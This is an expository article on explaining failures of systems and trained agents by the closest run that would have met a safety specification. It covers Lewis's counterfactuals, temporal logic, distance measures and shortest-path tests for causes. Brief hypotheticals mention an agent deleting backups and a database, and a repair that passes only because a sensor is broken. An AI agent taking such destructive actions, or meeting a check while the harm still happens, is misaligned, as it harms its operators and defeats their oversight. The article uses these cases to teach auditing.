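# Explaining a failed run by the closest run that would have met the safety specification

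## Failed runs, specifications and the closest run that would have passed

Explanation by the closest passing run diagnoses a failure in a computer system or an artificial agent. It takes a record of behaviour that broke a rule, searches for the most similar behaviour that would have kept it, and reports where the two differ. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed statements of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened" by comparing the actual world with the possible worlds most like it. Computer scientists adopted this idea to explain errors in programs. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) extended Lewis's theory to infinite sequences of events. The extension was meant to help explain the error reports of verification tools and the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from a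 numerical reward.

### A tank that overflows

In a small example, an agent controls the pump of a water tank that starts at level 0. In each step the agent either pumps, which raises the level by 1, or does nothing, which lowers it by 1 unless it is already 0. If the level reaches 3, the tank overflows and stays overflowed permanently. The safety specification is that the tank must never overflow. In the failed run, the agent pumped three times in a row, which raised the level to 3 and made the tank overflow, and then did nothing forever.

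One execution of a system, such as this one, is a run. Its formal record is a trace, which lists for each time step the set of basic statements true at that step. Two basic statements are enough here: p for "the agent pumps" and e for "the tank has overflowed". Let each entry record the state in which the step begins, together with the action the agent then takes. The failed run has the trace

{p} {p} {p} {e} {e} {e} …

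The overflow first shows in the fourth entry because the third pumping takes effect only at the end of the third step.

Controllers, servers and other systems that keep responding to their surroundings have no natural last step, so their runs are infinite. A computer can't store an infinite list, but it can store a lasso, which is a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. The sign ω marks the loop, so the failed run becomes {p}{p}{p}{e}^ω. Finkbeiner and Siber use an elevator that shuttles endlessly between the bottom and middle floors, and its run is also a lasso. Some infinite traces are not lassos. For example, if the agent pumped only in steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the trace would never settle into a loop.

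A specification formally defines which runs are acceptable. It is usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trace, read from its first step.

| Formula | Meaning | On the failed run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G ¬e | always: the tank never overflows | false, from the fourth step on |
| F e | eventually: the tank overflows at some time | true |
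| X p | next: the agent pumps in the second step | true |
| p U e | until: the agent pumps in every step until the tank overflows, and it does overflow | true |

The operators can be nested, as in G (r → F g), which requires that every request r eventually receive a grant g. The same language can describe the machine itself. Finkbeiner and Siber define their elevator by a formula with clauses such as "if it is at the bottom and moves up, it is at the middle floor in the next step", and the traces that satisfy the formula are exactly the elevator's possible runs.

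The tank's specification, G ¬e, is a safety property. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines a safety property as one for which every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For G ¬e, that beginning ends at the first entry containing e. F p, "the agent pumps at some time", is not a safety property, because an agent that has been idle for any number of steps may still pump in the next one. A log can therefore show when a safety property was violated, but the mistake that led to the violation may have come earlier. The tank's overflow appears in the fourth entry, but it was already inevitable by the end of the third, and the agent could have prevented it in any of the first three.

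### Where failed runs come from

A model checker is a program that determines whether every possible run of a mathematical model of a system meets a specification. If some run does not, the checker typically returns one as a counterexample. Given the tank, an agent free to pump or not, and the specification G ¬e, it might return the lasso above. Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, point out that a counterexample shows that an error exists but does not explain why. Groce, Chaki and colleagues, in *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, describe the work left to the user, who must decide whether the counterexample shows a real error or only a badly written specification or an over-simplified model, and then understand a real error well enough to find and change the faulty part.

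Failed runs also come from tests of trained agents. The standard model for these tests is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. The tank is an MDP with four states (levels 0, 1 and 2, and overflowed) and two actions, and all its probabilities are 0 or 1. If the pump instead jammed one time in ten, pumping at level 1 would lead to level 2 with probability 0.9 and back to level 0 with probability 0.1. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

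The policy "pump at levels 0, 1 and 2, do nothing once the tank has overflowed" produces the failed run. It also shows why repairing a run differs from repairing an agent. To skip only the first pumping, the agent would have to do nothing at level 0 in the first step and pump at level 0 in the second. No fixed rule based only on the level allows both, and the same problem arises for the runs that skip only the second or only the third pumping. Parreaux and colleagues treat runs and agents separately, comparing runs with runs in ordinary systems and strategies with strategies in two-player games.

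### Lewis's idea, with runs in place of worlds

Lewis held that "if A had held, B would have held" is true when B holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. (His full definition does not assume that there are most similar worlds.) Adding a condition to A can change which worlds are most similar, and so whether B holds in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) borrows an example from Nelson Goodman, "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". In some possible worlds someone strikes the match in a room without oxygen and it does not light, but those worlds differ from ours more than the statement requires, so they do not count against it. If the statement instead begins "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen", those worlds become the relevant ones, and the match does not light.

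For a failed run, the worlds are the runs the system could have had. "If the agent had not pumped in the second step, the tank would not have overflowed" is then true of the failed run, because the nearest run without that pumping keeps the other actions the same and its level never rises above 1. Other runs without that pumping do overflow, such as the one in which the agent pumps in steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, but that run is further from the failed run because it also adds two pumpings.

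Two runs of one program are easier to compare than two worlds, because they are lists that a computer can compare entry by entry. Philosophers have long argued over what could make one whole world more similar to ours than another. Groce and colleagues add that the alternative runs are hardly hypothetical, since any other execution of the program can be started and inspected just as well as the failed one. The comparison needs a similarity relation, an ordering that determines whether one run is at least as close to the actual run as another. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) uses such a relation to interpret Lewis's conditionals on the runs of systems with several agents. For the tank, counting the steps in which the agent acts differently is enough for now, though the choice of measure has large consequences.

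### Two questions about the same failure

Comparing a failed run with similar runs can answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which passing run is closest to the failed run. The second is whether the failure disappears in the closest runs that lack some suspected cause.

The first needs no suspect. One supplies the failed run, the specification and the similarity relation, and receives a run. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, call the result a minimal contrastive explanation: a passing run such that no other passing run makes only some of the same changes to the inputs. For the tank there are three, each with a single pumping left out:

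- without the first: { }{p}{p}{ }^ω, where the level peaks at 2;
- without the second: {p}{ }{p}{ }^ω, where it peaks at 1;
- without the third: {p}{p}{ }^ω, where it peaks at 2.

All three repairs are equally small, and nothing in the specification prefers one to another.

The second question is whether a suspected cause was in fact a cause of the failure. To answer it, we search all runs that lack the suspected cause, including those that fail, and check whether the nearest ones fail. Parreaux and colleagues give the example of a driver on a northbound highway that has three exits, A, B and C, into a small town. The driver takes exit B, goes straight east through the town, and hits a traffic jam on access road B at the far side. To test whether taking exit B was a cause of this, they measure the distance between routes by the number of positions at which the direction of travel differs.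 The two nearest routes that avoid exit B take exit A or exit C and then also go straight east, and both miss the jam. Taking exit B was therefore a cause, even though a driver could have taken another exit and still reached access road B through the town.

The two questions can give different information, although in the tank they seem to give the same, because each closest passing run omits one pumping and each pumping, taken as a suspect, passes the test. They differ in an example from Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, where an arbiter grants a shared resource to two users. Every request by user 1 receives a grant, and user 2 receives grants only as long as user 1 has never requested anything. Suppose the specification forbids any grant to user 1, and both users request in every step of the failed run. In the closest passing run, user 1 never requests anything, so the smallest change consists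 of infinitely many differences. If the suspect is user 1's request in the first step and only that request is removed, user 1 still receives a grant in the second step and the run still fails. The same holds for every other single request by user 1, so none of them passes the second test by itself, although all of them belong to the smallest change.

The arbiter also shows that the size of a repair is a poor guide to how many events were enough to cause the failure. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe define a sufficient reason as a set of events on the run that guarantees the outcome whatever else happens. Any one of user 1's requests is sufficient for the forbidden grant, yet avoiding the grant means removing all of them. In the tank example, guaranteeing the overflow takes all three pumpings, but omitting just one prevents it.

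A formal result connects the two questions, but it shows less than one might hope. Groce and colleagues prove that the failure always depends on the whole difference between the failed run and a closest passing run. Let D be the list of places where the two runs differ, and let the suspected cause be "the run disagrees with the passing run somewhere on D". A run that lacks this cause agrees with the passing run on all of D. Of all such runs, the passing run is the nearest to the failed run, because any other would also differ from the failed run somewhere outside D. Since the nearest run without the suspected cause passes, the failure depends on that cause.

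Groce and colleagues note that the argument works for any passing run, however far it is from the failed run. If we compare the overflow with a run in which the agent never pumps, we find that the overflow depends on "the agent pumped at least once in the first three steps", which is true but nearly useless. Choosing the closest run shortens the list D, but it does not show that each item on the list matters.

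Stricter accounts of causation therefore add a condition. In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) set three requirements for a cause: the cause and effect both hold on the actual run, the effect is absent from the closest runs without the cause, and no narrower property meets the first two requirements. "The agent pumped at least once" fails the third requirement because "the agent pumped in each of the first three steps" is narrower and also meets the first two. Under this definition, the narrower property is the cause of the overflow. The search for a closest passing run returns three answers that each identify one step, while the search for a cause returns one answer that includes all three steps.

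### What an auditor stands to gain, and how the answer can mislead

The main attraction of a closest passing run is its brevity. Groce, Kroening and Lerda observe in *Understanding Counterexamples with explain* that the counterexamples model checkers produce are often long and hard to follow, and the same is true of the log of an agent that has worked for hours. A closest passing run reduces such a record to the few places where it had to be different, and anyone can check that the altered run meets the specification. A popular alternative is to highlight the important events in the log, but this explains less. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) points out that a set of marked events does not show whether each was responsible individually or only together with the others. If three pumpings are marked in red, a reader cannot tell whether the agent should have left out one of them or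 all three.

Ties are the most obvious danger. When several passing runs are equally close, the tool that Groce and colleagues built picks one arbitrarily. An auditor who receives only the run without the second pumping may well conclude that the second pumping was the error and the other two were acceptable, though nothing about the tank supports that conclusion.

Some reported differences are only consequences of others. If a lamp lights whenever the pump is on, and the closest passing run differs from the failed one in its pumping, the lamp will differ too, and the explanation may list both as though both mattered. Groce and colleagues encountered this in ordinary programs, where a changed input carries over into every value computed from it, including values with no bearing on the violated rule.

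A repair can also satisfy the specification without preventing the harm. Suppose e means that an overflow sensor detects water, not that there is water on the floor. A run with a dead sensor then satisfies G ¬e even if the floor floods. If the search may vary the sensor as well as the agent's actions, breaking the sensor could count as just as small a change as omitting one pumping, and the search could return a run that passes only because the sensor missed the flood.

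Even a correct answer applies only to this run. Parreaux and colleagues distinguish backward-looking causes, which explain what happened in a given execution, from forward-looking ones, which hold across the executions a system might have. Exit B was a backward-looking cause of the driver's delay but not a forward-looking one, because other routes lead to the same jam. Similarly, leaving out the third pumping would have kept the tank from overflowing in this run, but an agent that still pumps whenever the level is below 3 will overflow it in the next.

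## Choosing the alternatives and the measure of similarity

The measure of similarity was the number of steps in which the agent acted differently, so leaving out any one of the tank's three pumpings counted as an equally small repair. That measure rests on three decisions, each of which can change the diagnosis: which runs may serve as alternatives, which differences between two runs count, and how those differences combine into an ordering.

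### Runs the system could have produced

Under the most permissive rule, the search can change any basic statement at any step of the trace, even if the machine could not behave that way. For the tank, this gives a useless answer. Every passing trace must lack the e's that the failed trace has from the fourth entry on. Deleting only those gives {p}{p}{p}{ }^ω, and no passing trace requires fewer changes. The explanation would then be that the agent should have pumped three times and the tank should not have overflowed.

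Parreaux and colleagues object that flipping statements along a trace changes the system. They think such methods suit complex temporal properties but give no insight into plain safety violations. They therefore compare the failed run only with other runs of the same system. Finkbeiner and Siber can impose the same restriction through the formula that describes their elevator, since only traces that satisfy it count as possible. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, imposes this restriction on planning agents by requiring that each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes that action. A robot can drop an object only while holding it, so in an alternative plan it must pick an object up before dropping it.

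For a trained agent, "runs the system could have produced" is ambiguous. The policy that overflowed the tank and the tank itself are both deterministic, so together they can produce only the failed run. To have alternatives, the auditor must include every run the tank allows under some sequence of actions, even sequences this agent would never choose. A closest passing run therefore shows what would have prevented the overflow, but not that the agent was at all likely to do it.

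### Why consequences should not count

Suppose that every difference between two traces counts, including differences in e. We can then test whether the second pumping caused the overflow by looking for the nearest run without it. If the agent leaves out that pumping and changes nothing else, the tank never overflows, and the new trace differs from the failed one in every entry from the fourth on. If the agent instead pumps in steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, the trace is {p}{ }{p}{p}{p}{e}^ω. The tank overflows two steps late, and only the second, fourth and fifth entries differ. The nearest run without the second pumping is therefore one that overflows, so by this test the second pumping did not cause the overflow. The test gives the same result for the first and third pumpings.

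Because the overflow is permanent, a run that avoids it accumulates differences from the failed run forever, while a run that only delays it soon matches the failed run again. Measuring similarity by counting all the resulting differences therefore ranks runs in which the harm still happens as closer, and this bias grows with how long the harm lasts.

In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine raised this problem in an objection that Lewis (1979) quotes and answers. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Suppose no such war ever happens. A world in which Nixon presses the button and a fault stops the signal is much more like ours than a world in ruins. If "closest" means "most similar" in the ordinary sense, the theory implies that pressing the button would have been harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis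 had proposed exactly this ordinary sense in 1973.

In reply, Lewis argued that the similarity used to evaluate counterfactuals differs from the similarity we judge offhand. He imagined a world w0 with deterministic laws, in which Nixon does not press the button and the launch machinery works perfectly. He compared it with four kinds of world in which Nixon does press it. A "miracle" is an event that violates the laws of w0.

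| World | What happens | Miracles | Agreement with w0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 | A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, war follows | one small | exact until just before the press |
| w2 | Nixon presses the button without any violation of law | none | never exact, even in the remote past |
| w3 | As in w1, but the signal vanishes in the wire | two small | exact until just before the press, approximate for a while afterwards |
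| w4 | As in w1, but the signal vanishes and so does every trace of the press | one small, one big | exact except for a short interval |

The agreement in w2 is never exact because, under deterministic laws, a difference at one moment requires a difference at every other. In w3 Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button and the click is still on tape. Removing all such traces, as in w4, takes many violations of the laws of nature, of different kinds and in different places.

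For the statement about Nixon to be true, w1 must be the closest of the four, and each comparison teaches something about the weights. Since w1 must be closer than w2, a long stretch of exact agreement is worth a small miracle. Since it must be closer than w3, approximate agreement is not worth even a small one. And since it must be closer than w4, exact agreement through the whole future is not worth a big miracle. Lewis concluded that the ordering must:

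1. above all, avoid big, widespread violations of law;
2. next, maximise the region of space and time in which the facts agree exactly;
3. next, avoid even small, local violations;
4. give little or no weight to approximate agreement, even in matters of great concern to us.

Some cases do not fit this ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on heads, someone tosses the coin, and it lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" seems true, but this requires the coin to land the same way in the alternative world, and the fourth rule gives little or no weight to that kind of agreement. Lewis acknowledged that different cases come out differently and wrote that he would like to know why.

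### Counting only inputs

Computer scientists answer Fine's problem differently, without ranking miracles. They divide the basic statements into inputs, which come from outside the system, and outputs, which the system computes, and they count only differences in the inputs. Suppose Nixon's case has two inputs, "the button is pressed" and "the wire fails". The world with the war changes one of them, and the world in which the signal dies changes both, so the war is closer. Differences that follow from a changed input do not count, however terrible or lasting they are.

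*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* measures distance in this way. Carelli and colleagues allow a similarity relation to use outputs as well, but they define a cause as a property of the inputs and say that similarity of inputs is usually what matters. Finkbeiner and Siber leave the set of statements open. For the elevator, they choose the actions "up" and "down" and leave out the floors. The approach resembles the interventionist theory of counterfactuals, in which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one sets a variable by force, cuts it off from its usual causes and recomputes whatever depends on it. The approach also handles Morgenbesser's coin if the toss is an input, because the toss then stays as it was and the bet wins.

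That proviso matters because the answer now depends on the list of inputs. In the tank whose pump jams one time in ten, a jammed pumping has the same effect as doing nothing. If the agent pumps three times and the second pumping jams, the level never rises above 1. The agent's actions are the same as in the failed run, so this passing run is at distance 0 from the failed run. Carelli and colleagues say an effect can have a cause only if it occurs in every run with the actual inputs, so by their definition the overflow of the unreliable tank has no cause.

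Adding "the pump jams" to the inputs restores an answer, but it also adds three new repairs of size one, each of which amounts to the claim that the pump should have jammed. If the auditor holds the agent's policy fixed and varies only the jams, no finite number of jams prevents an overflow, because the policy resumes pumping after each jam and three successful pumpings in a row are enough to cause one. The list of inputs thus determines in advance whether the auditor can attribute the failure to the agent, the equipment or chance. An auditor who wants to know what the agent did wrong should vary the agent's actions and hold the chance events at their actual values wherever the record allows it.

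### Four ways to order the tank's runs

From here on only the agent's actions count, so the failed run is {p}{p}{p}{ }^ω. At least four measures can order the alternatives.

The subset relation compares runs by which changes they make, not by how many. One run is at least as close to the failed run as another if every change it makes is also among the other's changes. Let D(t) be the set of pairs (n, x) such that the run t and the failed run disagree about statement x at step n. Then t₁ is at least as close as t₂ exactly when D(t₁) ⊆ D(t₂). Leaving out only the second pumping is therefore closer than leaving out the second and the third. But leaving out only the second and leaving out only the third are incomparable, meaning that neither is closer and they are not tied. Finkbeiner and Siber defend this on the grounds that two changes at different positions may be equal in number but lead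 in different directions. The drawback is that a run with one change is not closer than a run with a thousand changes elsewhere. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* treats the subset relation as the standard one, although the relation violates the limit assumption.

Prefix distance depends only on how long two runs agree from the start. If their longest common prefix has n entries, the distance is 2^(−n), so each additional matching entry halves it.

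Hamming distance counts the positions at which two runs differ.

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of entries that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run into the other. Unlike Hamming distance, it counts an insertion or deletion as a single edit, even though every later entry shifts.

All the runs in this table keep the tank from overflowing:

| Actions | Change | Closest by subset? | Prefix | Hamming | Levenshtein |
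| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| { }{p}{p}{ }^ω | first pumping left out | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {p}{ }{p}{ }^ω | second pumping left out | yes | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| {p}{p}{ }^ω | third pumping left out | yes | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| {p}{ }{p}{p}{ }^ω | pause inserted after step 1 | no | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| {p}{p}{ }{p}{ }^ω | pause inserted after step 2 | no | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| {p}({p}{ })^ω | third pumping left out, then pumping every other step forever | no | 1/4 | ∞ | ∞ |

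Prefix distance selects the third pumping as the place to intervene, because that was the last moment the agent could still prevent the failure. What the agent does afterwards doesn't affect the distance, so the last run in the table, with its endless extra pumping, is as close as the run that only leaves out the third pumping. Under Hamming distance, the three omissions are equally close and the two pauses are further away, since a pause leaves a gap at one step and adds a pumping at step 4. Under Levenshtein distance, the pauses are no further away than the omissions. The pauses are arguably better advice, because the agent still pumps three times and only has to spread the pumping out.

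The gap between Hamming and Levenshtein distance grows with the length of the log. Suppose an agent alternates between pumping and resting for 1,000 steps, and an alternative run does the same but starts one step late. The runs differ at all 1,000 positions, but two edits, an insertion at the start and a deletion at the end, turn one into the other.

The measures differ even more on whether a particular pumping caused the overflow. Under Hamming distance, the step count used so far, each of the three pumpings caused it.

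Under prefix distance, none of them did. The nearest runs without the third pumping are all those that begin {p}{p}{ }, and one of these pumps in steps 4 and 5 and overflows. The same happens with the first and second pumpings.

Under Levenshtein distance, the second and third pumpings count as causes but the first does not, because one way to avoid pumping in step 1 is to insert a pause at the beginning, after which the agent pumps three times and the tank overflows one step late. This is the third different verdict on the same failure, although the tank and the agent's actions have not changed.

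Like Lewis's ranking, prefix distance favors exact agreement up to the point of divergence and ignores approximate agreement later. Lewis could rely on the laws of nature to determine what happens after that point, because in a deterministic world they allow only one future. The tank's rules leave the agent's later actions open, so prefix distance treats careful and reckless continuations as equally close.

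### Testing a suspect with shortest paths

Parreaux and colleagues turned these distances into a test that a computer can run. Their systems consist of states, transitions between states, and labels on the states. A suspected cause is a set C of states, and the effect is either reaching a set E of final states or avoiding it. Take a run that visits C and shows the effect. Then C is a cause, relative to a distance d, if two conditions hold:

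- the system has some complete run that never visits C;
- among the runs that never visit C, all those at the smallest distance from the actual run lack the effect.

The definition requires the effect to be absent from all of the closest runs, so if two runs tie for closest and one of them still shows the effect, C is not a cause. The definition does not require C to be small, so a set that contains irrelevant states can still count as a cause.

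Parreaux and colleagues show how much depends on the distance d with a system in which two runs avoid the suspect. Both leave the actual run at the first move, so they are equally close to it under prefix distance, and because one of them still reaches the effect, the suspect is not a cause. Under Hamming distance on the labels, the run that avoids the effect is closer, because it has the same labels as the actual run while the other differs in one. The suspect is then a cause. However, the result reverses because of two changes, from prefix to Hamming distance and from states to their labels. Prefix distance on the labels would also favour the run that avoids the effect.

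The choice of labels also matters in the example of the driver who took exit B and met a traffic jam on access road B. Each stretch of road is labelled only with a direction, north, east or south, so "go straight east through the town" looks the same from every exit, and leaving by exit A or C counts as a very small change. If the labels were street names, a route that left by another exit and came back to access road B would share more of them with the actual route, and could count as closer. Fine's problem would then return, because street names, unlike directions, record where the driver ended up rather than what the driver chose. Prefix distance also causes trouble here, because it treats every route that continues north past exit B as equally close. A single such route that doubles back to the jam would be enough to rule out exit B as a cause.

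The test for Hamming distance is a search for shortest paths. Applied to the first six steps of the tank, with the second pumping as the suspect, it goes as follows:

1. Draw one column of points for each step, with one point in the column for each level of the tank.
2. Connect the points by the actions that lead from one to the next. An action costs 0 if the agent took it at that step of the failed run and 1 otherwise, so the cost of a path is its Hamming distance from the failed run.
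3. Delete the suspect, here every connection that pumps in step 2.
4. Find the cheapest path that ends in an overflow. It pumps in steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 and costs 3.
5. Find the cheapest path to any ending. It leaves out only the second pumping and costs 1.
6. Compare the two. Since 1 is less than 3, every nearest run without the suspect avoids the overflow, and the second pumping is a cause. Had the costs been equal, it would not have been.

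For runs of different lengths, Parreaux and colleagues compare the two runs up to the end of the shorter one and add the difference in length. For Levenshtein distance, each point in the diagram combines a state of the system with a position in the failed run. A step can advance both (a match or a replacement), only the system (an insertion) or only the position (a deletion). Every step except a match adds 1 to the distance.

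Prefix distance doesn't require weights for the differences between runs. The algorithm finds the last point at which the suspected cause could still be avoided, then checks whether every continuation from that point that avoids the cause also avoids the effect.

All three tests take polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the system and the run. They can still be slow, because the size of the system is its number of states, and a controller with 30 on/off variables can have more than a billion. The algorithms also need a finite failed run, a complete model of the system and a suspected cause to test. Parreaux and colleagues leave the search for small causes to future work.

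Parreaux and colleagues do offer one theoretical argument for Hamming distance. In Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation, equations compute each variable from earlier ones, and an intervention overrides an equation. Parreaux and colleagues turn such a model into a tree of runs in which each step either follows the equation or is labelled "intervention", so the Hamming distance from the undisturbed run is the number of interventions. When every variable has only two values, each but-for cause (something without which the effect would not have happened) is also a cause by their definition. With more values, a but-for cause can fail to meet that definition. Suppose the pump also had a double speed. Replacing the third pumping with a pause prevents the overflow, so the third pumping is a but-for cause. But replacing it with double-speed pumping is an equally small change and does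 not prevent the overflow, so the third pumping is not a cause by their stricter definition.

### What experiments have shown

Parreaux and colleagues recommend prefix distance when nothing is known about the system's structure or the meaning of its labels. They recommend Hamming distance when the system moves through fixed layers, as when a counter rises at every step, and Levenshtein distance when the labels are actions. They present this advice as their judgment and leave experiments on which distance suits which situation to future work.

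The most similar experiment since then concerns single decisions by a classifier, not sequences of events. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) showed 167 people a selection from 85 explanations of the form "with these features changed, the model would have decided otherwise". The decisions were whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. Participants rated each explanation for qualities such as plausibility, detail and how satisfying it was. The researchers compared these ratings with seven computed measures, including the number of changed features (a Hamming distance) and the total size of the changes.

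Across all 85 explanations, neither of these measures correlated with overall quality by more than 0.1 in either direction, but the results differed by topic. For mushrooms, both had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues read as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, most correlations were positive, which they read as a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. The difference between topics is more certain than the direction of the preferences, because the questionnaire coded the most favourable answer as 1 and the least favourable as 4.

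This evidence applies only loosely to failed runs. With 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only large effects. Every explanation came from a single method that looks for nearby alternatives, so participants may never have seen a very distant one. They were also lay people judging whether an explanation satisfied them, whereas an auditor needs one that locates a fault. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the shortest list of changes is the most helpful, or that a measure chosen for one kind of system will work for another.

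### Distance between plans

None of the four measures depends on what an action does. If the agent could also shut down the whole plant, replacing one pumping action with a shutdown would add the same distance as replacing it with a pause. Belle partly accounts for what actions do by considering which facts a plan affects. In this account, a counterfactual explanation is an executable plan that reverses the outcome and is as close as possible to the original plan.

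Belle considers three distances. The first is the difference between the two plans' lengths. The second is the difference between the plans in how many kinds of changeable fact appear in the rules for their actions. The third option is to minimise both together.

The examples involve a robot that can pick up, drop, repair and quench objects, where quenching means cooling an object so fast that it becomes fragile. The robot picks up a sturdy object and drops it, and the object survives. To break it, the robot has to pick it up, quench it and drop it. This alternative adds only one new kind of fact, fragility. A longer plan in which the robot first picks up and drops an unrelated object also adds only fragility, since "being held" and "being broken" are not new. Belle concludes that counting facts alone does not exclude irrelevant actions, and adds plan length to the measure to exclude them.

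Measuring similarity by plan length alone also fails, as one of Belle's examples shows. The original plan is to pick up a glass object, drop it and repair it. To explain how the object could have ended up broken, Belle proposes the same plan without the repair, which is one action shorter. But under the stated definition, a plan to pick the object up, drop it and pick up the pieces is closer to the original. It also has three actions, so its distance is 0, even though the last action is pointless.

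In the tank example, even the combined distance distinguishes few plans. Every three-step plan with at least one pumping has the same length as the failed plan and involves the same facts, the level and the overflow. Leaving out two pumpings is therefore as close to the failed plan as leaving out one. Because the distance compares only totals, two plans that involve entirely different facts can also be at distance 0. Counting the facts that only one of the two plans involves would fix this, and adding that count to a Levenshtein distance would penalise both the plant shutdown and the pointless extra action.

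The approach still has an advantage over counting all consequences, because a permanent overflow adds only one fact to the total however long it lasts. Fine's problem therefore does not fully return. Belle also allows the search to return several plans that are within a chosen distance and meet an extra condition. For the tank, a search for every passing run within Levenshtein distance 1 returns the three omissions and the two pauses, and an auditor learns more from all five than from any one of them.

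### Signs of an unsuitable measure

Some patterns in the distances are warning signs. If every passing run is infinitely far away, the measure is probably counting a lasting consequence of the failure. If a passing run is at distance 0, something outside the list of inputs decided the outcome. If dozens of very different runs are at the same distance, the measure leaves out whatever distinguishes them.

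Some effects of the measure appear only when an auditor looks at several failures together. Under prefix distance, the diagnosis is always the last step at which the agent could still have avoided the failure. Suppose the specification forbids losing both the backups and the database, and an agent deletes the backups in step 40 and the database in step 900. Prefix distance picks out step 900, however reckless step 40 was. When diagnoses always fall on the last chance to avoid failure, that pattern comes from the measure, so it is little evidence about how the agent behaves.

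The format of the log can also determine which run is closest. If the tank's log recorded each pumping as three entries (opening the valve, running the motor and closing the valve), leaving out one pumping would have a Hamming distance of 3. Another repair that changed a single entry would then look smaller, though nothing about the tank had changed. Recording the same run in coarser or finer steps and repeating the search is an easy way to detect this.

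The plant shutdown is a small repair with enormous side effects, which suggests that changes need different weights. Parreaux and colleagues note that their shortest-path test still works if each pair of labels has its own distance. A pause could then count as 1 and a shutdown as 50, though someone would have to justify those weights.

Lewis's procedure suggests how to defend the weights in a similarity measure. He began with counterfactuals he took to be true and looked for an ordering of worlds that reproduced them. An auditor can similarly plant faults and keep a measure only if the closest passing run undoes the planted fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection to Lewis that weights fitted to our verdicts have no independent justification, and this applies here too. The auditor can partly answer this objection by fixing the weights on planted faults before looking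 at the failure under investigation, because anyone who adjusts them afterwards can make almost any step of the run look like the one that mattered.

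## When no closest run exists, or several cannot be compared

The tank had three closest passing runs. Some specifications have no closest passing run, because for every passing run there is another that is closer to the failed run. When there are several closest runs that cannot be compared, Lewis's definition of "would" can make a statement and its opposite both true, because it presupposes that any two alternatives can be ranked.

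### Alternatives that get closer without end

Finkbeiner and Siber use the example of an elevator that serves a bottom, a middle and a top floor. In every step it moves up or down, except that a move up from the top or down from the bottom leaves it in place. In the actual run it starts at the bottom and alternates between up and down forever. The similarity relation is the subset relation on changed actions, so one run is at least as close to the actual run as another if it changes only actions that the other also changes.

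What would have happened if the elevator had eventually only moved down? In LTL the supposition is F G d, where d stands for "the elevator moves down". Many runs satisfy it:

| Run | Steps changed |
| --- | --- |
| down forever | 1, 3, 5, 7, … |
| up, down, then down forever | 3, 5, 7, … |
| up, down, up, down, then down forever | 5, 7, … |

The table continues forever, and each run in it is closer than the one above. Any run that satisfies F G d must change every upward move from some step on. Undoing the first of those changes gives a closer run that still satisfies F G d, so there is no closest run.

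The limit assumption excludes such cases. Under this assumption, whenever some world satisfies a supposition, there are closest worlds that do. Finkbeiner and Siber report that Lewis rejected it because it generally fails where worlds can differ by continuous amounts. If a pipe is one metre long and we ask what would have happened had it been longer, 1.1 metres is closer to the actual length than 1.2, 1.01 is closer still, and no length above one metre is the closest. Nothing about the elevator is continuous, but the assumption fails there too because the elevator has infinitely many steps.

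The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's competing theory makes the even stronger assumption that each supposition has a single closest world. For the tank, there would then be a fact about which pumping the agent would have left out, although nothing about the tank determines it. A tool that returns only one of several closest runs encourages its user to make the same assumption. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* follows Lewis and does not make this assumption.

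*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* states the limit assumption in a stricter form, which forbids every endless chain of ever closer alternatives. Closest runs can exist even where this form fails. For example, the runs in which the elevator moves down in the first step include an endless chain. The chain starts with the run that moves down forever. The next run restores the actual upward move in step 3, the one after that also restores it in step 5, and so on. But the run that changes only the first step is closer than every other run in which the elevator moves down first, including all those in the chain.

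If "would" meant "in all the closest runs", every claim about a supposition with no closest runs would be true by default. For example, it would be true that if the elevator had eventually only moved down, it would have ended up at the bottom, and also true that it would have ended up at the top. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* finds this flaw in an earlier definition of causes. An automated audit with the same flaw, which checks whether the failure disappears in all the closest runs without a suspected cause, would report the suspected cause as a cause whenever no such runs exist.

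### "Would" and "might" without closest runs

Lewis's definition never mentions closest worlds. Write r ≤ s for "r is at least as close to the actual run as s". Then "if A had held, B would have held", in symbols A □→ B, is true in two cases:

- no run satisfies A;
- some run r satisfies A, and every run s ≤ r that satisfies A also satisfies B.

The run r acts as a threshold. Further out, A may occur without B, but from r inwards it never does.

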